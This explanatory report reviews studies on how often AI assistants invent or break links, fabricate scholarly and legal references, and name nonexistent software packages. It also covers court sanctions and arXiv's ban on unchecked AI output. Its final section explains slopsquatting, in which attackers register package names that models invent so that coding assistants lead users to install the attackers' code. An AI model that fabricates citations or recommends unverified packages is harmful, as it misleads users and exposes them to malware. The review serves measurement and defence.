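ChatGPT answers that involved a search cited an average of four links. At these rates, at most about one in seven of those answers contained a link labeled fabricated or dead.

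Even 1.9 percent probably overstates how often ChatGPT invented a link in these answers, because the archive has gaps. Across the four platforms, 97 percent of the links labeled fabricated (3,387 of 3,482) came from search results, compared with 95 percent of all cited links.

Some false alarms probably also come from pages that opened for the user but had disappeared by the time the researchers checked the links, since some of the conversations date from 2023. If every link from search was once real, at most 95 of the labeled links could be invented, or 0.05 percent of all the links cited. The true rate may be higher, because the "unclear" column could include some invented links, including links to unregistered domains.

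These figures also leave out the answers in which invented links seem most likely. Judging by the averages they report, Amani and colleagues counted links only in answers that used a search, and ChatGPT searched in just 6 percent of its 690,754 turns. The table would therefore omit any address that ChatGPT wrote from memory in the other turns. DeepSeek's export format ties citations only to search results, so the researchers could not have seen an invented one. The ChatGPT links that did not come from search went overwhelmingly to Wikipedia, where addresses are easy to guess because they closely follow article titles.

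Amani and colleagues also checked the links from their controlled test, in which newer models all received the same 1,000 prompts. The archive test labeled 1 of GPT-5.3-chat's 534 links fabricated, 6 of Grok-4.3's 4,406, and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790 (1.8 percent). Claude's rate was also the highest on the prompts for which every model searched, with 22 of 1,009 links labeled fabricated, compared with 1 of 509 for GPT-5.3-chat and none of 795 for Grok. Its higher rate therefore isn't explained by the fact that it searched far more often than GPT-5.3-chat. All of the Claude links labeled fabricated had come from its search results, so the difference may come from the search tools rather than the models' tendency to invent links.

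### Links that people click

Some of the largest counts come from Ahrefs, which sells tools for getting websites noticed in search engines. *New Study* (Law, 2025) covers 16 million web addresses from two Ahrefs products. About 10.4 million were links that people had clicked in an AI assistant to reach a website that uses Ahrefs's visitor statistics. The other 5.7 million were links that assistants had cited, clicked or not, and for which Ahrefs's web crawler had recorded a status code.

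| Source of the link | Clicked links that failed | Cited links that failed | Share of cited links with a code on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.01% | 2.38% | 62% |
| Claude | 0.58% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Copilot | 0.34% | 0.54% | 75% |
| Perplexity | 0.31% | 0.87% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0.21% | 0.86% | 47% |
| Mistral | 0.12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Google Search | 0.15% | 0.84% | 67% |

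The Google row is the most useful part of the study because it shows how often links fail when no language model has written them. Its figure for clicked links covers 629 million addresses that people reached from Google, and its figure for cited links covers the top 20 results of 400,000 searches. Cited links from Perplexity and Gemini failed at almost the same rate as Google's, as one would expect if they were copied from a search index. ChatGPT's rate was nearly three times as high. Law could not separate dead links from fabricated ones, so some of ChatGPT's extra failures may be real addresses from its training data whose pages have since moved.

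Law reports that AI assistants send visitors to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google does. This figure weights six assistants equally, so Mistral, with 6,760 links, counts as much as ChatGPT, with 8.3 million. Weighted by number of links, the assistants' failure rate is 0.88 percent, nearly six times Google's, though ChatGPT largely determines both results.

Both tests probably miss many fabricated links. The clicked test counted a page as missing only if its title contained "404" or "not found". Links to invented domains could never appear in it because no website existed to record the visit. In the cited test, Ahrefs left out addresses that its crawler had never recorded, which would include many invented ones. Ahrefs had no status code for more than half of Gemini's links, so Gemini's good result is weak evidence.

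Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the subject. Law is its director of content marketing, and the article promotes a forthcoming feature for finding hallucinated links. But Law plays down the problem, noting that AI assistants supply only 0.25 percent of an average website's traffic, compared with 39 percent from Google.

### Requests for one particular article

Links have failed far more often when the user wants the address of a specific page. Any relevant page from the search results can support an answer to a general question, but a particular article has only one or a few correct addresses. If the search misses them, the model has to decline or guess.

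In June 2024, Nieman Lab asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations by ten publications whose owners had licensing deals with OpenAI. ChatGPT usually named the right outlet but often got the address wrong. Its link to a story in *The Atlantic* about pirated books had the right section, year and month, but ended in `books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324` instead of `books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363`. The wrong link redirected to a different *Atlantic* story, so checking only whether it opened would have missed the error.

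Nieman Lab did not calculate a failure rate, but its reporter noticed that the links ChatGPT put in parentheses as its sources were right much more often than those elsewhere in an answer. Links were most likely to break when the reporter asked for the original story after ChatGPT had identified it. This pattern would make sense if the software took the links in parentheses from search results and the model wrote the others, but OpenAI declined to explain how either kind worked.

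The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a larger test in February 2025, reported in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of a Google search.

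In the Tow Center's test of eight AI tools, the beta version of Grok 3 linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, or 77 percent. More than half of Gemini's answers also had fabricated or broken links. Such links were much rarer in the other six tools, although the eight together answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. The Tow Center did not separate fabricated links from dead ones, but link rot is unlikely to explain many of the failures because the right articles were online and easy to find. Each query ran only once, and some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, which limited what those tools could find.

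In the donated conversations, by contrast, only 0.5 percent of Grok's links were labeled fabricated or dead, and some of those conversations used Grok 3. The difference in task probably explains more of this gap than any improvement xAI made to the product after the beta, since nearly every link Grok cited in the donated conversations came from a search result.

### The newest models with published figures

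Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran as a research agent with a search tool and instructions to cite its sources. Link failure rates for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranged from 0 to 5.9 percent. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks, and the two Gemini models had the highest rates of the 11. Two open models had much higher rates, with 16.1 percent for OSS-120B and 19.2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

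The good results are notable because Onweller and colleagues counted blocked pages and timeouts as failures, while Rao and colleagues excluded some of these. However, Onweller and colleagues may have used fewer than the 130 questions they describe. Their success rates, such as 16.7 and 83.3 percent, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

They also varied the limit on tool calls for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2 to 150. The share of working links stayed between 92 and 100 percent, with no downward trend as the limit rose. This counts against the suggestion by Rao and colleagues that fabrication builds up over many search steps, at least for these two models.

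None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate, but the card's hallucination measures don't include how often links fail.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Newest models | Links counted | Fabricated | All failures |
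|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, DRBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | In answers to research questions | 3.0–13.3% | 5.4–18.5% |
| Rao and colleagues, ExpertQA | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly search results | Not reported | 4.2–9.4% |
| Amani and colleagues, donated chats | Four chatbots, 2023 to 2026 | Cited in answers with a search | 0.3–1.9% | 0.5–3.5% |
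| Amani and colleagues, controlled test | GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 | Cited in answers with a search | 0.1–1.8% | 0.6–2.8% |
| Law, cited | Four assistants, 2025 | Cited and known to the crawler | Not separated | 0.5–2.4% |
| Law, clicked | Six assistants, 2025 | Clicked by a visitor | Not separated | 0.1–1.0% |
| Tow Center | Eight search tools, early 2025 | To one requested article | Not separated | 77% for Grok 3, over 50% for Gemini |
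| Onweller and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | In research reports | Not separated | 0–5.9%, excluding open models |

How often links fail probably depends most on whether the model searched the web, and almost every figure in the table comes from systems that could. Rao and colleagues cite a study of medical questions by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which models without web access produced valid links only 40 to 70 percent of the time. The models with search in that study did not invent links.

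The failure rate also depends on which links are tested. People click only some of the links they see, and Law's clicked links failed less than half as often as the cited ones for most of the assistants included in both tests. The two tests detected missing pages differently, though, so the choice of links may not explain the whole gap.

Two teams tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their results give a rough idea of how much the method alone can change the measured failure rate. Rao and colleagues found that 9.4 percent of its links failed, while Onweller and colleagues found 1.1 percent. Rao's team counted every link the search tool returned, asked for scholarly sources and sent quick automated requests. Onweller's team counted only links in the finished report, used software that could load complex pages, and retried after errors. This eightfold difference is larger than most of the differences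 between models within either study.

The rates from 2026 are mostly lower than those from DRBench, but the methods changed along with the models, so it is hard to say how much newer models have improved. The fairest comparison is within the test by Onweller and colleagues, which included several pairs of older and newer models. The failure rate fell from 1.7 percent with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 1.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it rose from 1.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

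## How often are scholarly and legal references invented?

Many references in papers and court filings have no link, so a reader has to search for the title or case name to find out whether the work exists. In tests published in 2026, models asked to list papers invented roughly 10 to 95 percent of them. In August 2025, invented references made up about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of the total in papers that researchers had posted or published. This rate is presumably lower because most references in papers don't come from a chatbot and authors catch some of the invented ones that do.

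### What models produce when asked

In 2023, Walters and Wilder ran one of the first tests. They had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The rate also depends on the task. GPT-4's was 47 percent when Agrawal and colleagues asked it only for titles.

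Naser's own audit covers ten small and mid-size models from six developers, all without web search. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields and asked either for the most influential papers or for recent advances. They told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed. Software then looked for each of the 69,557 references in three publication databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. In the main results, Naser counts any reference that scores below 80 as invented. A looser version uses a cutoff of 65.

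| Model | References | Invented, strict (below 80) | Invented, loose (below 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
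| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The loose column is probably closer to the share of references that don't exist. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of references, and it classified 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79 as real works. Such a reference may have a wrong year or a garbled title, but a reader could still find the paper. Only 6 percent of the references that failed the strict test resembled nothing in the databases.

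The rates also mix two tasks, because some of Naser's prompts gave the model a list of real papers and asked it to pick five. The total of 69,557 references includes these picks. Judging by the numbers of prompts and responses, each model should have made about 3,030 picks. GPT-5-mini cited only 3,555 papers in total and GPT-5-nano 3,293, so most of their references may have come from the lists. Copying from the lists may explain their low fabrication rates better than Naser's suggestion that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when they are confident.

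Answers from memory alone seem to have been much worse than the table implies. At the strict threshold, 74.1 percent of references failed when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55.0 percent when it asked for influential papers. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7 percent, as expected if references picked from lists lowered the average. All ten models did worse on recent papers, which have had less time to appear in training text.

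The strict rate also varied by field. It was 26.6 percent for language processing and AI, 39.4 percent for biomedicine, 41.8 percent for climate and environmental science, and 50.1 percent for structural engineering, where many papers are behind paywalls. Newer models weren't always better, as Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds. Size seemed to help, as Llama 4 Maverick had lower rates than the smaller Scout at both.

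Naser also concludes that models invent references only because people ask for citations, based on a control in which 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. But the control prompts, printed in the paper's appendix, included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The models followed that instruction, so the control can't show how often they add invented references to ordinary answers.

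### Filters that need no database

Naser found that a reference is much more likely to be real if several models suggest it. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5 percent matched a real publication, compared with 87.4 percent of those cited by two models and 95.6 percent of those cited by three or more. Asking one model the same question three times worked nearly as well. Of the titles that came up at least twice, 88.9 percent were real, compared with 28.6 percent of those that came up once.

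Naser overstates the gain over trusting a single model by calling the increase from 16.5 to 95.6 percent a 5.8-fold improvement. A single model's answer also contains titles that other models would cite. By the same strict test, 58 percent of all the references were real, so the fairer comparison is between 58 and 95.6 percent. Models may also have agreed on some titles because they chose real papers from the same supplied list.

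The filter also favours famous papers and throws away real but obscure ones, which are often the ones a researcher needs help finding. It would work less well for software packages, because Churilov found that different models often invent the same package name. Paper titles are longer, so there are more ways for two invented titles to differ.

Naser also trained a classifier to spot invented references from their text alone, using 27 features such as title length and number of authors. Given one real and one invented reference, the best version rated the invented one as more suspicious about 88 percent of the time. This fell to an average of 83 percent for references from language models left out of its training data, and to 67 percent for Kimi K2.5. Invented references had fewer authors, and 5 percent of them included "et al.", compared with 22 percent of real ones.

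These results probably overstate how well the classifier works. Authors and year made up 40 of the 100 points in the score used to label references as real, so features of the author list partly predict the score itself. A short author list is weak evidence against any particular reference, and the classifier could at most help someone choose which references to look up first.

### A wider range in computer science

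*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. The models had to give 10, 20 or 30 references per prompt, in a fixed format. The researchers compared only titles and counted a reference as invented if no database or web search found a title at least 90 percent similar. When they hand-checked 400 of the references counted as invented, 392 were labeled correctly.

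DeepSeek V3.1 invented the smallest share of its references, 14.2 percent, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the largest, 94.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 21.8 percent, GPT-5 50.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.5 percent. The average across models ranged from 28.8 percent for research on computation and language to 80.2 percent for digital libraries. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 27.6 percent for works dated 2000 to 98.8 percent for those dated 2025, which few of the models could have seen in training.

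Two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, appear in both studies. In *GhostCite*, DeepSeek invented 14.2 percent of its references and Maverick 45.8 percent, but Maverick did slightly better under Naser's loose threshold. A model's rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

Turning on web search made no consistent difference in *GhostCite*. However, Xu and colleagues used a third-party service and warn that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools. That seems more likely than search having no effect, since few links from working search tools are invented.

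The researchers also asked the 13 models to judge whether 100 references from published papers were valid. Average accuracy was 38 percent, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing at random. This suggests that the items were unusually misleading or that some answers were unusable, so the score may not represent how models would do on ordinary reference lists. It is still a reason to be cautious about Naser's check of the scoring, which relied on a model rather than people.

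### What survives into published work

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three sites for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

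The researchers searched two large publication databases for each title, used GPT-4o-mini to remove non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some references that still had no match were real works missing from the databases, and others had formatting errors, so an unmatched reference was not necessarily invented. Both problems existed before chatbots, and the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022.

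Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that earlier share as a baseline and count only the excess above it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1.0 percent of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025. Out of a million references from 2025, 14,000 would be unmatched. About 10,000 of those would be ordinary failures, and the other 4,000 would be the estimate of invented references. The method can't identify which 4,000 were invented, but the estimate doesn't require that, and no author is accused because a source is merely hard to find.

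| Repository | Papers examined | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

From these trends, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four repositories took in 146,932 invented references in 2025. This number is less exact than it looks. The data end in August, so the last four months are a projection. PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the August total, but the researchers examined only a tenth of its recent papers and apparently scaled up the result.

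They call the estimate a likely lower bound because their matching allows small errors and checks only the title. The main reason it could instead be too high is that the share of unmatched references might have risen even without AI. For example, databases take time to index new work, so a paper from mid-2025 that cites other 2025 papers may have more unmatched references than an older paper. The Google Scholar search should find many of these, but perhaps not all.

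Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references in an otherwise normal list. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Removing the few worst papers would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

### How many get past moderators and journals

The research team, which included arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but 78.8 percent of all invented references were in manuscripts the moderators accepted. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably made most of their rejections because of other faults.

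Journals seem to have caught an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. This comparison relies on tracking individual references, which the excess method was designed to avoid. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, and there would have been no reason to remove them, so the true survival rate for invented references may be lower.

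Maxim Topaz and colleagues found much smaller numbers in a separate audit of biomedical papers, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

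The 0.27 percent rate from Zhao and colleagues implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, since the PubMed Central papers they sampled have about 51 references each. Topaz and colleagues found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Much of the difference is probably because Topaz and colleagues kept only references tagged with a PubMed identifier, the number that the database gives each article. An invented article has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if the reference carried another paper's number. According to Practical Neurology, the team measured how many of its flags were right (91 percent) but not how many invented references it missed. Its figure of "one in 277" is therefore best read as a minimum.

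Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team flagged remain in the literature unchanged. Zhao and colleagues show that a growing number of references to nonexistent publications have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so someone who looks up an invented title may now find a record of it.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and compared it with the rate of invented references across arXiv's subfields. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in estimated AI use account for about a fifth (0.44² ≈ 0.19) of the variation in that rate between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

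These correlations alone do not show that AI use caused the unmatched references. Careless or inexperienced authors may rely more on AI and also check their references less, which would produce a correlation even if AI contributed nothing to the errors. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers without unmatched references. AI use in abstracts is also an indirect measure, since an author can use a chatbot to polish an abstract and still find every source by hand.

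The timing is stronger evidence. Careless authors existed before 2023, but the unmatched share stayed flat for almost three years and then rose in all four repositories. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause. But mills also predate chatbots, and AI could produce the increase partly through mills that get their references from chatbots. A change in database coverage could raise the unmatched share, but it would not explain why the share rose more in papers that looked AI-written.

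It is still unclear why the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the lag to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper, but preprints appear much faster and show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents made it easier to generate citations automatically. Since systems that search invent fewer references than those that don't, this would explain the rise only if the new tools led many more authors to let a model supply their references.

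*GhostCite*, whose researchers reviewed references by hand, found at least one invalid reference in 604 (1.07 percent) of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The yearly share was between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. People can also produce bad references without AI. For example, sixteen papers cited a paper called AugMix under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on a conference website.

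Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish causality. Elsewhere they write that participants in their user study who used AI inserted more invalid citations, but the study they describe was a questionnaire about habits, with 94 usable responses. In it, 39 respondents said they copied citation records without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

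The evidence makes AI the likely cause of most of the increase since 2023. But it can't show that AI produced any particular reference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to punish the author.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, a view he later called naive (Willison, 2025).

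Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 116 cases when Willison looked in May 2025 and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The database grew by just under three cases a day between the first two counts and about five a day between the last two. These rates are based on when cases entered the database, which only roughly tracks when courts decided them.

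Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not show what share of filings contain invented cases. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and it also covers other errors, such as real cases that a filing misrepresents. Its growth could come from more invented citations, more alert judges or both. Such counts also miss fakes that nobody notices, as National Magazine points out about a similar Canadian tally of 249 cases. National Magazine also describes a Quebec ruling in which the judge appears to cite cases that don't exist, though nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

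Courts have one advantage over journals in catching invented references, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case cited against their client, while a peer reviewer gains little from checking 50 references.

### What institutions did in 2026

Judges have imposed much harsher penalties than the fine in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, imposed a fine and referred the attorney to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules requiring filers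 to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

The main AI conferences began rejecting papers over invented references. At ICLR 2026, at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed case and let authors appeal (ICLR, 2026). ACL, a conference on language processing, went further and removed papers it had already accepted. In its final checks, it found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent work. ACL applied the penalty whether a person or a model had written the reference, so it didn't have to prove AI use.

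Such penalties need human review because automated flags are often wrong. In *GhostCite*, software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. Only 739, or 29 percent, were invalid. Most of the others were real papers that the software had missed.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave invented references as one example in the announcement, which 404 Media quoted. All co-authors normally share responsibility. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask to return after the year, but many must first submit work that has passed peer review. This restriction typically ends after three such papers.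 CERN Courier describes the ban as enforcement of arXiv's existing policies, not a new rule.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubts are reasonable because arXiv was already receiving more than 3,000 invented references a month in August 2025, mostly a few to a paper, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, and someone must examine each case to establish "incontrovertible evidence". The ban may still deter authors who fear being caught, but the published audits of arXiv end before it began, so they can't show whether it does.

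## Can attackers exploit software names that models invent?

An invented software name can lead to a stranger's program if the stranger registered the name first, whereas an invented web address usually leads to an error page. Researchers have got AI agents to fetch and run test programs this way. Real attacks are harder to document. None of the best-known incidents has good evidence that a model invented the name, an attacker exploited it and a user was harmed.

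### From an invented name to an installed program

The main package registries are PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. When someone runs an install command, a program called a package manager downloads whatever the registry holds under the exact name typed. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov points out.

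If a chatbot's code names a package that nobody has registered, the install command fails and does no damage. But if an attacker has registered the name, the command succeeds, and the attacker's code can run during the installation or later, when the programmer's software loads the package. The programmer sees no error, and checking only that the name exists won't reveal the problem.

In one of Churilov's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a tool that draws a diagram of a database. It recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, a package that did not exist, and gave a fabricated link to its page on npm's website. An outsider could not have exploited this name, because only the owner of the `@dbml` prefix can publish under it.

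Attackers were using wrong package names long before chatbots.

| Attack | The mistake it relies on | Where the attacker gets the name |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person mistypes a package's name | Misspellings of popular packages |
| Dependency confusion | A company's software looks for an internal package in the public registry | Leaked or guessed names of internal packages |
| Slopsquatting | A language model invents a name | Names that models produce when people ask for code |

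Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting", according to Vaughan (2026). "Slop" is slang for careless AI output. Unlike typosquatted names, invented names need not resemble real ones, so a filter that blocks near misspellings of popular packages will miss many invented names.

In an early demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package on PyPI under a name that models had invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to DZone, and Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The download count includes automated scanners and mirror sites, which fetch every new package but rarely that many times.

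### How often models name packages that don't exist

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues provided the baseline in *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. According to Churilov's summary, an average of 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names, 81 percent of which were each produced by only one model.

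To exploit an invented name, an attacker needs models to produce it repeatedly. Xygeni (2026), a software security company, describes a test, apparently from the same study, in which researchers ran each prompt ten times. Of the invented names, 43 percent appeared in every run and 58 percent more than once.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The models returned 199,840 answers.

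| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in the first column and best in the second because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1 percent of its answers that did contain code named an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the five models.

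The rates also depend on the questions. Models invented 2.3 and 3.1 percent of the packages they named in answering the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8 and 5.4 percent in answering the two sets of model-written questions. Every model did worse in Python (4.4 to 6.0 percent) than in JavaScript (1.7 to 2.9 percent), the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suspects that Python's less regular naming gives models more ways to build a plausible wrong name, but did not test this.

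All five models invented the same 104 names, probably because they share training text and naming habits. These names are the most useful to an attacker. They make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for 42 percent of the times a model named an invented package (2,699 of 6,363).

Outsiders cannot register at least four of the 104 names, because they begin with a prefix that belongs to the Ember project. Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, judged the other 12 npm names registrable. PyPI's security team reported that 41 names on Churilov's earlier list were registrable, but did not say which. The list has changed since then, so there is no current total of registrable names.

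### What the corrections changed

The fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026, replaces every number in the first three. The earlier versions compared the names with package lists from 2025, so packages added later counted as invented. They also counted some module names in correct code as invented packages, because a Python module's name can differ from its package's. For example, the Pillow package is loaded as PIL.

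The new version checks each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also accounts for whether the package existed when the model named it. The measured rates of invented names across models fell from 4.6–6.1 percent to 3.6–5.0 percent.

The number of names shared by all five models was revised from 127 to 104. The 127 was a miscount, as the stored data contained 139. Of those, 26 were correct module names, 5 belonged to packages that already existed, 1 came from an error in extracting names, and 3 remain unclear, leaving 104. Vaughan's July 2026 post still gives the figure of 127, in the same sentence as the 576,000 code samples, as if both came from one study.

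The corrections also complicate the comparison with 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues extracted names in much the same way as Churilov, and their figures probably include some of the same errors. By the old method, the 2026 models scored between 4.6 and 6.1 percent, close to the 2024 average of 5.2 percent for commercial models. The evidence therefore shows no clear improvement among commercial models.

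Open models appear to have improved much more, from 21.7 percent to DeepSeek's 4.8 percent, but the first figure averages many models, several of them small, while Churilov tested a single large one. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov could study this because the list of shared names became public by accident. Churilov sent the list in confidence to PyPI's security team and Socket on 29 April 2026, but the next day it also went into the paper's public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. The other invented names had never been public. If publishing names attracts attackers, the names on the list should have been registered more often than the rest.

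By 7 November, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. One was among the 104 on the published list and 24 were among the other 2,178, about 1 percent of each group. Churilov's main test compared only names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching these for length and frequency, Churilov found no registrations among 87 published names and two among 101 unpublished ones.

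A study this small could reliably detect only a very large effect. If publication had raised the registration rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. In the abstract, Churilov emphasises that the 95 percent interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but this tighter limit depends heavily on the two registrations in the comparison group. When Churilov compares the list with all the unpublished names, the interval allows an increase of up to 4.2 points, which would be about five times the usual rate.

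The leak was also obscure. An archived copy of the list had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a popular website published the names.

Churilov did not inspect 22 of the 25 new packages. Two others are empty, and the publisher of one describes it as a reservation. The remaining package contained malware, and npm removed it. So at least one person published malware under a name that a model had already invented, though there is no evidence that they got the name from a model.

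On average, 2.7 percent of the answers contained an invented package, and 1.1 percent of invented names gained a real package within six months. If those names came up as often as the other invented names, roughly 3 in 10,000 answers would by then have pointed to a package registered after the models invented its name. Most of these packages may be harmless, but the estimate reflects how little attackers seem to have tried so far. An attacker who registered the most common invented names would reach far more people, and could probably find those names for little money, since Churilov's whole survey cost only about $1,160 in model fees.

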